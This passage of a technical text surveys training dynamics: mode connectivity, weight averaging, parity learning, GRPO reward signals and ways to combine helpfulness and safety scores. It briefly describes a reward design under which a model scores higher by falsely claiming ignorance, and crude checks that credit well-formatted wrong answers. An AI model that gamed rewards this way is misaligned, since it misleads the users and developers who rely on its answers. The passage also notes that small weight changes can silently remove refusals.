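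Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes. When a run stopped at a positive loss, they used exact arithmetic to check that the loss curved upwards in every direction and that a true local minimum lay within a minute distance. The share of runs that ended at such a minimum was:

| Neurons in the target | No extra neurons | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
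| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none found |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18.0% | none found |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none found |

One of the bad solutions with six neurons shows how a network can get stuck when it has almost succeeded. Five of the neurons almost match their own targets, but each also points partly towards the sixth target. The sixth neuron points away from that target. To reach the perfect solution, it would have to reverse direction while the other five stopped pointing partly towards its target, but every small step in any direction raises the loss.

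Adding two extra neurons was enough to avoid bad minima in every case tested, up to networks of 20 neurons. Safran and Shamir warn that bad minima might still exist in larger networks with two extra neurons. With one extra neuron, the number of failures grew quickly with the size of the target, so a fixed number of extra neurons may not be enough for harder tasks.

A language model with billions of parameters is likely to have plenty of spare capacity for a small change in behaviour, but that capacity helps only if training can use it. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This restriction could in principle close off paths that would be open if every weight could change.

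### Averaging language models trained for different rewards

Fine-tuning usually changes a language model's parameters only slightly. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are much better connected by straight lines than independently trained models are. However, Ainsworth and colleagues cite work by Juneja and colleagues in which fine-tuned models were not always connected.

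Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, applied this to several objectives at once. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model, to follow instructions. They then trained separate copies of it with PPO and LoRA, each for a different reward, and averaged the copies' weights. For two copies, the result is λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where λ ranges from 0 to 1 and sets the trade-off. A developer can change λ later without more training.

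For this to work well, every reward R should satisfy

R(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) ≥ λR(θ₁) + (1 − λ)R(θ₂)

The averaged model's score should be at least the average of the two models' scores. This held in experiments on summaries, question answering, film reviews and an assistant. In the summary task, one reward model judged completeness and the other factual accuracy.

Rame and colleagues compared the averaged models with models trained from the outset on weighted sums of the two rewards, which requires a new run for each weighting. They measured the area between each set of results and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging came close to the other method on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly beat it on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

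These results are good evidence that the specialised models had no barrier between them on either reward, but weaker evidence about other models. All the copies started from the same place and stayed fairly close to it, and Rame and colleagues say that the method fails for networks trained from scratch. Outside the summary tasks, all the language reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, so the objectives may not have conflicted much. The comparison also covers only models that this kind of fine-tuning can reach, so neither set of results would include a better model that it cannot reach.

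A good score for the averaged model also doesn't mean that it meets both requirements together. In the library example with two independent habits, suppose that one specialist always admits ignorance and never suggests anything, scoring 0.6, while the other always suggests something and never admits ignorance, scoring 0.7. Averaging their probabilities gives a model that does each half the time and scores 0.95. This score easily satisfies the inequality, but the model gives the combined answer only a quarter of the time and still scores below the confident guess.

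*On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) constructs curved, low-loss paths between language models fine-tuned separately with LoRA, and finds models along them that behave differently from one another. Two fine-tuned models can thus be connected by a low-loss path without being interchangeable.

### The region in which refusals survive

A model can also stop meeting one requirement while still meeting others. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, using four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna). They moved each model's weights in random directions, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no standard refusal words.

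All four models kept refusing within a region around their original weights and abruptly stopped outside it. Peng and colleagues call this region a safety basin, and it was wider in larger models. General capability, by contrast, was highest at the original weights and declined gradually. Models that had lost their refusals still wrote fluent text, so a developer who checked only for fluency would miss the loss.

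The refusal score barely changes inside the basin, so training can improve helpfulness there without losing refusals. But the score's gradient is also close to zero there, so it provides little information about how near the edge is. Testing random directions may be a poor way to locate the edge, because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random. A few harmful training examples can move a model out of the basin.

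*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the size of such a region, or basin, to guarantee a minimum level of safety after fine-tuning. The guarantee is derived from how well a model tolerates random noise in its weights. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. The guaranteed minimum is higher for wider basins and falls as the weights move further from their original values. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin as the set of limited changes to the weights, along two random directions, that keep the rate of successful harmful requests below a chosen threshold.

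### Paths that training may not find

The programs that found curved paths between models were given both ends in advance, while training uses only the model's current position. If the loss along a path is exactly flat, the gradient has no component along it, and only random noise moves the model towards the other end. A low path therefore shows that no unavoidable barrier separates the two models, but it doesn't show that training will get from one to the other.

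A path over a low barrier can be hard to find even with noise. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks trapped at a local minimum. The loss rises by only about 0.003 along the lowest path out, but the escape time implied a far larger effective barrier. The logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, so reducing the learning rate can lengthen the escape time exponentially.

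Most of these measurements also come from supervised learning, in which every example has a correct answer. Ainsworth and colleagues say that gradient descent is noticeably less robust in policy learning, which includes the reinforcement-learning stage of training an assistant, so low barriers between image classifiers are only indirect evidence about that stage.

An average can also hide rare failures. For DenseNet-40-12, the average loss on the path rose from 0.0008 to 0.0046. The loss could have risen slightly on every image. It could equally be that the probability of the correct class fell by a factor of about 150 on one image in 1,300 and didn't change on the others. If a joint requirement matters in only one conversation in ten thousand, a model could fail it completely with hardly any effect on its average score.

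A more direct reason for caution is that good models can make different test errors. Draxler and colleagues found that their trained ResNets and DenseNets shared at most 70% of their mistakes, so moving from one to another fixed some errors and introduced others while the total stayed almost the same. Ainsworth and colleagues ask whether merged models forget rare examples and recommend thorough checks before anyone uses one. To find out whether a joint behaviour survives along a path between models, researchers need to test points along the path with prompts that call for that behaviour.

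### Steep walls and finite steps

Even a path with no barrier can be hard to follow if it is a narrow valley with steep walls. If the valley bends, a step along its floor ends up partway up a wall.

Suppose that the valley floor is an arc of a circle with radius 1 and that the loss at distance v from the floor is 5,000v². A step of length 0.1 tangent to the floor ends about 0.005 away from it, which raises the loss by 0.125. A step of 0.01 raises the loss by only about 0.00001, but training then needs ten times as many updates to cover the same distance. The longer step therefore causes a rise in loss that doesn't occur along the floor itself.

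The wall then pushes the model back, and if the learning rate is too high, the model lands further up the opposite side, as with the matching modules. But a large step may pass over a barrier much thinner than the step itself, without landing on the slope that would push the model back.

Sharpness is how steeply the loss curves around the current point. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) measured it in language models with 170 million parameters and found that it is extremely high early in training. Large learning rates at that stage caused plateaus and sudden jumps in the loss unless training began with small steps and gradually increased them. A developer who saw such a plateau might blame a conflict between objectives or a barrier between models, when a smaller step would have been enough to get past it.

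## Targets that give no signal until every part is right

Some plateaus persist however small the steps are, because partial progress towards the target doesn't change the score. The standard example is the parity problem. In one version, there are thirty switches and a lamp that lights whenever an even number of three particular switches are down. Someone who has identified two of the three still predicts the lamp no better than chance, because the third switch reverses the result half the time.

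### Two hidden bits

Each switch is a bit xᵢ that is +1 (up) or −1 (down) with equal probability. If only x₁ and x₂ matter, the label is their product, y = x₁x₂. Among the examples with x₁ = +1, half have the label +1 and half have −1, and the same is true of each of the other bits.

Suppose a model predicts y with a weighted sum p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the loss is the average of ½(p − y)². The slope for the weight wᵢ is

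wᵢ − average(y xᵢ)

and that average is zero for every i. The gradient would be exactly the same if x₇ and x₁₉ were the hidden pair, so it contains no information about which bits matter.

A weighted sum could never represent the product anyway. A model that can is the product of two weighted sums, one with weights uᵢ and one with weights vᵢ. Its loss is

½ + ½ average(p²) − (u₁v₂ + u₂v₁)

Only the bracket depends on the hidden pair, and it contributes −v₂ to the slope for u₁. If the weights start at about 0.01, this contribution is also about 0.01 in size. Training starts close to a saddle point, like the one xy has at the origin, and can leave it only slowly.

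Each additional hidden bit multiplies the signal by another small number. Suppose the model multiplies k sums, each over a separate part of the input containing one hidden bit, and the weights on the hidden bits start at 0.01. The useful slope starts at 0.01 for two hidden bits, 0.0001 for three and 0.000001 for four. With exact averages and a learning rate of 0.01, those weights need about 400 updates to reach 0.5 with two hidden bits, 10,000 with three and 500,000 with four.

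### Lower bounds, and what they leave open

A different network design does not get round the problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, asked how much the gradient at a fixed point changes when someone picks a different set of hidden bits. They proved that its variance across the candidate sets is at most

G² / (number of candidates)

where G² bounds the average squared size of the gradient of the model's prediction. With 30 bits there are 435 possible pairs, 4,060 triples and about 155 million sets of fifteen. If any subset of d bits might be the right one, the bound is G²/2ᵈ. Sampling noise or rounding error then easily hides the difference between one target and another.

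Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one wide hidden layer to compute the parity of a random subset of its input bits. With around 30 input bits, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time, though it was large enough to represent the parity of any subset. They attribute the failure to uninformative gradients rather than to local minima or saddle points.

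A learner that uses statistical queries never sees individual examples and receives only noisy estimates of averages over the data. An older result shows that such a learner needs on the order of nᵏ queries to find k hidden bits among n. For three bits among fifty, that is about 125,000 queries, although twenty individual examples would usually rule out all the wrong triples.

These bounds do not prove that every form of gradient descent fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on single examples. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the impossibility result to finite data sets, but its proof lets an adversary choose the small errors in the gradient. The paper also notes that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way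 to solve simultaneous equations, finds the hidden bits quickly from about d examples.

### Progress that the loss does not show

Ordinary networks can learn small parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports training many network designs to compute the parity of k hidden bits among n, where k was 2, 3 or 4 and n was 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every main design solved each problem within 100,000 steps from at least a fifth of the random starts. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, close to the statistical-query limit, though the growth became steeper for larger n.

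Most of the training curves showed a long period without visible progress and then a sudden drop in error. Training was probably not finding the answer by chance, because some runs would then have succeeded almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples were used in training.

Barak and colleagues argue instead that the weights on the right bits grow steadily while the predictions stay near chance, as in the multiplied sums above. They proved that an idealised network of that kind, trained with infinitesimally small steps, has an error of at least 49% for nearly all the time before it converges. A flat score is therefore poor evidence that training has stopped making progress. They also give an example where training the layers together works but training them one at a time cannot.

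### Staircases

A target with the same hidden bits becomes much easier if smaller sets of them also predict something. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare

z₁z₂z₃  and  z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

where the z's are three hidden bits among d. The first is parity. In the second, z₁ alone correlates with the target, so a network finds it quickly. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives z₂ a useful slope, and z₃ follows in the same way. Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn the second target from a number of examples proportional to d, but not the first. Methods that only adjust weights on a fixed list of features need on the order of d³ examples for both, so the saving comes from building new features on ones already learned.

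The condition is that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ meets it, and the network finds each bit separately before the four-bit term matters. Abbe and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary and, with some exceptions, sufficient for very wide two-layer networks trained in a particular regime.

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) call the largest number of new bits that a network must find at once the "leap". They conjecture that training time on d input bits grows roughly as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is smaller than two. For 1,000 bits, that is about a million steps for the staircase and a billion for three-bit parity, ignoring constants. They proved one version of the conjecture for a class of targets on Gaussian data.

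### Supervising the intermediate steps

If a target gives no signal for partial progress, a developer can sometimes provide one by labelling the intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each containing a line that sloped upwards or downwards, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Identifying the slopes and computing their parity were each easy separately, but a network trained only on the final answer learned the task for one or two images and failed completely for three, even after 20,000 iterations. When the network also received the correct slope for each image during training, 2,500 iterations were enough.

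Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, added labels for intermediate results to the parity task. They paired up the hidden bits, labeled the parity of each pair, then paired up those results, and so on. For eight hidden bits, this gives four labels, then two, then the final answer, and every step combines only two values. They proved that with these labels, a simple recurrent network can learn the parity of half the input bits in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the input length. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results at each step, a practice called teacher forcing. When it later uses its own results instead, its final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps.

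Kim and Suzuki similarly proved that a one-layer transformer learns the parity in a single, carefully chosen gradient update with teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, a logarithmic number of updates is enough if the model can use extra data to check its intermediate results. The steps the model writes are a simple chain of thought, the working a language model writes before its answer.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer can first learn parity with a chain of thought, then learn to answer in one step as training shortens the chain. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a related result for a transformer with log₂ k layers. In the experiments of *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on final answers scored 66% on 8-bit parity and 50% on longer inputs. When training set a target for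 the running result at every position, 15 of 18 transformers solved the task without writing a chain, so a direct solution existed that training on final answers alone had not found.

Showing the intermediate steps in only some training examples may be enough if reinforcement learning follows. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples wrote out every running product, and the rest gave only the answer. Even after more than ten million examples, the model left out the running products and scored no better than chance when it always output its most probable token. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded correct final answers, then quickly raised accuracy to 100%.

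The explanation is that the model had already learned the long calculation but used it in only a quarter of its sampled responses. Long responses were nearly always right and short ones were right half the time, so long responses made up 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%, of the correct ones. If training keeps only correct responses, the odds of a long response double in each round. Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simplified model that the two training stages succeed together unless long demonstrations are exponentially rare, though reinforcement learning could still fail if it starts too early.

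A model can reach the correct final answer through incorrect steps. In parity, for example, two mistakes cancel out, and *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes that rewarding only the final answer also rewards many faulty chains of reasoning.

### When three requirements must succeed in one sample

An all-or-nothing reward for three requirements is easier to train on than parity, because meeting one more requirement never makes success less likely. If a model meets the requirements independently with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its expected reward is q₁q₂q₃, and the derivative with respect to q₁ is q₂q₃. This derivative is positive whenever q₂ and q₃ are above zero, but it is only 0.04 when each probability is 20%, compared with 0.25 when each is 50%.

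Policy-gradient training has to estimate this slope from samples, and samples with a reward may be rare:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all three | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | about 12% |
| 50% | 12.5% | about 88% |

If three requirements are independent, making each one 2.5 times as likely to be met makes joint success nearly sixteen times as common. In practice, the requirements may not be independent. If the habits that make an answer more helpful also make it less cautious, joint success can be much rarer than the product of the separate success rates.

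When every response in a group fails, all the rewards equal the group mean and the group gives GRPO no training signal, even if some responses meet two requirements and others none. A group in which every response succeeds also gives no signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability that all rewards in a group are equal as (1 − p)ᴳ + pᴳ, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. At a success rate of 95%, 44% of groups of 16 contain only successes.

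The average success rate over many prompts understates how often a group of answers to the same prompt gives no training signal. A model that always succeeds on half its prompts and always fails on the others has a success rate of 50%, but the rewards within each group are identical. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that variation between prompts can only increase the share of such groups. In its measurements, 90% of groups of two had identical rewards.

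A model can learn something from failures if training compares them with a fixed reference instead of the group mean. Training then makes failed responses less likely, which shifts probability to other responses. The same paper proves that this increases the chance of success on average. But the benefit is tiny when the model almost never succeeds, because the slope of a small softmax probability is proportional to the probability itself.

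### Finding the first successes

Demonstrations are the most direct remedy. If fine-tuning on good answers raises the chance of meeting each requirement from 20% to 50%, most groups of sampled answers will contain a success that reinforcement learning can use. Pretraining can provide some of the same benefit when its data already contain such answers.

Larger groups help when success is uncommon but not negligible. At a joint success rate of 0.8%, a group needs 87 responses for an even chance of at least one success and 287 for a 90% chance. At a rate of one in ten thousand, it needs nearly 7,000 for an even chance. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* reports that doubling the group size from 4 to 8 raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 28.4% to 81.7% with Dr. GRPO. Replacing the advantage formula with a simpler one called Sign also raised accuracy, to 73.8% with groups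 of 4.

Training can also discard groups in which every response gets the same reward, then sample more. *EP-GRPO* (2026), in its review of remedies, describes a method called DAPO that does this. The discarded responses still use compute. At a success rate of 0.8%, getting one useful group of 16 takes about 133 responses on average, including the discarded ones.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a graph-search task on which the starting model never succeeded. Denser rewards, diversity bonuses and better assignment of credit to steps all failed to help. Adding easier examples to the training set eventually let the model solve the hard ones, without any change to the algorithm.

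A curriculum can also shorten the task by giving away part of the solution. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If training reveals the first nine steps, the model succeeds on half its attempts. It can then practise the last two steps, then the last three. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) automates this with AdaBack, which reveals more of a solution when the average reward is low and less when it is high.

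AdaBack was tested on a chain of 16 linked parities, using a model of about one billion parameters and 1,024 training examples. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. Supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model only the format, while AdaBack taught it the whole task in fewer than 700 iterations. AdaBack also improved results on mathematics benchmarks, but not for models that had already been tuned to follow instructions or had seen most of the problem types before. The method needs worked solutions to reveal during training, which a developer may not have.

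*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) adjusts such prefixes to keep the success rate near 50%, where a pass-or-fail reward gives the most contrast between attempts. The method reached the baseline's high scores in coding and mathematics up to twice as fast.

Partial credit makes rewards more likely to differ within a group without changing the task. With a third of a point for each of three requirements and a 20% chance of meeting each, only about one group of 16 in 45,000 would have identical rewards, compared with 88% of groups under the all-or-nothing reward. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows how much the starting success rate matters without partial credit. A thousand training steps with a reward only for complete success raised maze-solving from 66.1% to 72.9%, but success on a harder puzzle called FlowFree rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

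Credits should be combined in a way that reflects how the requirements depend on each other. *LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores for requirements that apply together, but discounts later steps when an earlier one fails. With a discount of one half, an answer that fails the first of three steps and passes the others gets 0.33 instead of 0.67. Training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.7 to 71.5, compared with 67.6 without the structured reward.

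*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that more frequent reward sometimes lowered the success rate, and that agents struggled with necessary steps that earned no reward themselves. A developer therefore needs to know how partial credit changes the target.

### Rewards that cancel over an episode

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of extra reward that does not change which behaviour is best. The developer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state s is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, training adds

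γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later reward counts. Over an episode of three steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so it cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total over T steps as γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero in an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential. In a task that ends, setting the potential of every final state to zero removes it. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the agent's behaviour does not affect, so the extra reward adds the same constant to the return of every strategy.

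Suppose a model fills in the earlier weekly rota one employee at a time, γ is 1, and Φ counts the employees satisfied so far. If the rota satisfies eleven of the twelve employees, the model gains eleven points along the way and loses them all when the rota is finished, so its total reward is still 0. If the rota satisfies all twelve, the model gains and loses twelve points but keeps the original reward of 1.

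*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse, that without further assumptions about the task, no other reward for transitions between states, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, is sure to preserve the best behaviour. It also corrects a common claim that going round a loop earns no extra reward. Some steps in the loop may earn extra reward, but looping cannot raise the discounted total.

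Potential-based shaping changes when reward arrives, which helps methods that estimate the value of each intermediate state. It does not help GRPO when only whole responses are scored. All responses to a prompt share the same starting state s₀, so shaping changes each total reward by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean removes that change. If all sixteen responses in a group fail and receive equal rewards, their rewards are still equal after shaping.

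### Credit for a finished answer

Partial credit creates contrast in such a group because it stays in the total. This amounts to omitting the final term that subtracts it in the formula above, so the total depends on the answer and the guarantee no longer applies.

In the library example with two independent habits, a bonus of 0.5 for each habit changes the expected score to

1 + 0.1x + 0.2y + 1.2xy

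Both slopes are now positive everywhere, so the barrier is gone, and the combined answer is still best. But suppose the same bonuses apply when the model knows the answer. If a plain correct answer rates 1.5 and a false claim of ignorance with a suggestion rates 0.6, the bonuses raise the second to 1.6, and the model does better by pretending not to know.

Partial credit can change which way of answering scores best, even when every credit is accurate. Suppose one way meets all three requirements 40% of the time and none otherwise, while another always meets exactly two. An all-or-nothing reward gives them average scores of 0.4 and 0, but a third of a point per requirement gives them 0.4 and 0.67. Reliably meeting all three would still earn the highest score under both rules. The rules can differ in how they rank the imperfect models that training passes through, and training may settle on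 one of those models.

When partial credit depends on a crude check, a model can also learn to satisfy only the check. *Physics-R1* (2026) found that its five-part reward gave some credit to wrong solutions for correctly formatted mathematics, and it recommends a simple reward for the right answer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses partial credit only at the start. For the first 100 steps it rewards each test that a program passes, and then it rewards only programs that pass every test. Learning was faster and steadier than with the strict reward from the start, and the final stage optimises the original target.

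### Which case helpful, honest and harmless behaviour resembles

Ordinary conversation looks much more like a staircase than like parity. A rater can prefer the more accurate of two unhelpful answers, or the more useful of two answers with mistakes, and a reward model trained on such choices gives graded scores. A pretrained model has also been trained on many answers that combine the three properties, so it is likely to produce some itself. These are reasons to expect a signal, though the parity experiments did not test these properties.

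In safety training, the signal may be missing because every response succeeds. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO training on 30 prompts, with eight responses to each. All eight responses to a harmful request could be refusals that earned the full reward, and all eight responses to a harmless request could be equally helpful. Such prompts stop contributing, and the few that remain dominate the updates. The paper offers this as an explanation for weak results on small prompt sets, but did not measure how often it happened.

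Long tasks with a single strict grade at the end are harder. If an assistant has an independent 95% chance of behaving well in each turn, it gets through 50 turns without a lapse only about 8% of the time. The confident guess in the library example has a different problem. Its gradient points away from both changes, so larger groups would only measure the wrong direction more accurately.

A developer can check which problem is present by scoring each requirement separately on the same samples. If three requirements are each met in half of the responses and all three are met together in about an eighth, ordinary sampling should find enough successes. If all three are met together in only 1%, the requirements interfere with each other, and the developer can look for the reason in the responses that meet two of them.

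## Combining several scores into one reward

A developer can score helpfulness, honesty and safety separately, but a policy-gradient method needs a single reward for each response. Combining the scores into one number is called scalarisation. The rule used to combine them determines which model earns the highest reward and affects whether training can reach that model in small steps.

### Five rules

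Let h be a model's score for helpfulness and s its score for safety, each between 0 and 1. These are the main ways to combine them:

| Rule | Reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | wh + (1 − w)s | w∇h + (1 − w)∇s |
| Minimum | min(h, s) | ∇h if h is lower, ∇s if s is lower |
| Product | hs | s∇h + h∇s |
| Gate at threshold t | s + h if s ≥ t, otherwise s | ∇s + ∇h above the threshold, ∇s below it |
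| Strict priority | compare s first and use h only to break ties | ∇s until s can rise no further, then the part of ∇h that leaves s unchanged |

Here is how they rate four invented models:

| Model | h | s | Equal-weight sum | Product | Minimum | Gate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.190 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.245 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| U | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
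| V | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

All four are Pareto-optimal, but the rules don't all select the same one. The sum selects P, because a high score on one objective makes up for a low score on the other. The product selects Q, and the minimum selects U, the most even of the four. Strict priority for safety selects V. The gate selects Q, but raising the threshold to 0.4 excludes Q, and the gate then selects V.

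The product's gradient weights the slope of each score by the other score. At h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the slope of the safety score gets nine times the weight of the slope of the helpfulness score, so training works mainly on the lower score. But if both scores are 0.01, both weights are also 0.01, and the gradient is a hundredth of that of the sum h + s. When both scores are zero, the gradient is zero. This is the same saddle point as in xy, and it becomes a plateau when the rewards are pass-or-fail.

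GRPO partly offsets this weakness because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the spread of rewards in the group. Two responses with products of 0.0001 and 0.0004 therefore get the same advantages as two with products of 0.1 and 0.4. This helps only with graded scores. With pass-or-fail scores, a group in which no response passes every requirement still gives no signal.

Developers use products where one failure should cancel everything else, as OpenAI did with safety and helpfulness. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained a model that reads images and text with the reward

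0.9 × (judging × thinking × answer) + 0.1 × format

The judging score is 1 if the model correctly decides whether a question needs step-by-step reasoning. The thinking score is the average of three pass-or-fail checks on that reasoning, and the answer score measures correctness. The main reward is the product of these three scores, so a lucky guess at a hard question, with no reasoning, earns at most 0.1. Shu and colleagues compare the product to a logical AND, although a correct answer whose reasoning passes two of the three checks still gets two-thirds of the main reward.

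They also fine-tuned the model on 400,000 worked examples before reinforcement learning and removed unsolvable questions from the reinforcement-learning data. Both steps help keep the product away from zero. Adding the thinking score raised results on four reasoning tests by 1.6 to 3.2 points over training on answers alone. This shows that a product can work after good preparation, but not that it works better than a sum.

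### Models that no weighted sum will choose

If we plot every available model with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, the Pareto-optimal models form the Pareto front. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and raising the sum moves that line outwards. The model with the highest weighted sum is the last one the line touches.

If the front bulges outwards, every point on it has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights, but if it curves inwards, only the two ends of the dent do. Among the four models, Q and U lie in a dent, because a straight line from P to V passes above both. P has the highest weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.45, and V has the highest when it is below, so no weight selects Q or U. A developer who gradually lowered the weight from 1 would see no change until about 0.45, and then a jump from P to V.

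The same thing happens on a smooth front. Suppose that the best available models have h = a² and s = (1 − a)², for a between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is

wa² + (1 − w)(1 − a)²

The weighted sum's second derivative with respect to a is 2 for every choice of weights, so the sum curves upwards and its maximum is always at an end of the front. With equal weights, the sum is 0.5 at each extreme and falls to its lowest value, 0.25, at the balanced model (a = ½). Training that starts near the balanced model and moves along this front would therefore drift towards an extreme.

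The minimum does not have this problem. To favour a particular model on the front, a developer can divide each score by that model's score on the same objective and maximise the smaller ratio. The chosen model then gets 1, and no other model can get more because it would have to beat a Pareto-optimal model on both objectives. The product can favour models in shallow dents in the front but not in deep ones. No choice of exponents in hᵖs¹⁻ᵖ makes it favour U over the other three.

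### Good averages without joint success

A language model samples its responses, so it can behave sometimes like P and sometimes like V. If it behaves like P about 71% of the time and like V otherwise, it averages 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.41 for safety, which equals Q on helpfulness and beats it on safety. Mixing can produce any average on the straight line from P to V, so the achievable averages no longer have a dent between those two points.

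It does so only on average. Suppose that a model is helpful but unsafe half the time, and safe but useless otherwise. It averages 0.5 on each score and never meets both requirements. Other models with the same averages do much better:

| Model's responses | Average h | Average s | Responses that meet both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half helpful but unsafe, half safe but useless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Helpful half the time and, independently, safe half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
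| Half meet both, half meet neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

For pass-or-fail scores, the share of responses that meet both is

average(hs) = average(h) × average(s) + covariance(h, s)

The covariance measures how much the two successes tend to occur together, and it is −0.25, 0 and 0.25 for these three models. A weighted sum does not reflect it, because the average of the sum depends only on the average of each score. A product or minimum does not reflect it either if the developer averages each score across responses before combining them. Only a rule that rewards joint success within each response distinguishes the three models. With pass-or-fail scores, the product and the minimum for a single response are identical, since both equal 1 if the response meets both requirements and 0 otherwise.

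A response that meets both requirements still earns the highest reward under h + s, which is 2. If the model can produce such responses reliably, the sum favours them too. Problems arise when the model can't yet do so and one requirement is much easier to meet than the other.

### Normalising the total or each score

GRPO adds another complication, because it rescales rewards within each group after combining them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, show how this loses information. They take two pass-or-fail rewards and two sampled responses. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and normalises the total. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

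| Requirements met by the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

When two responses are compared and one meets neither requirement, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one requirement or both. GDPO gives it twice the advantage if it meets both. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

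Separate normalisation also gives more weight to rare successes. For example, a group of eight answers to a mathematics problem might contain one that is correct but long, six that are wrong but short, and one that is wrong and long. The first seven each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of 0.35. Before the batch rescaling, GDPO gives the correct answer 0.85 and each short wrong answer 0.19. The six short wrong answers together still have a larger total advantage than the correct one.

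GDPO cannot separate every combination of rewards. If two of three responses meet only the first requirement and the third meets only the second, the two sets of normalised scores are opposites. With equal weights, the combined advantage is therefore zero, as it is in GRPO. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, which is true for each reward before the two are combined.

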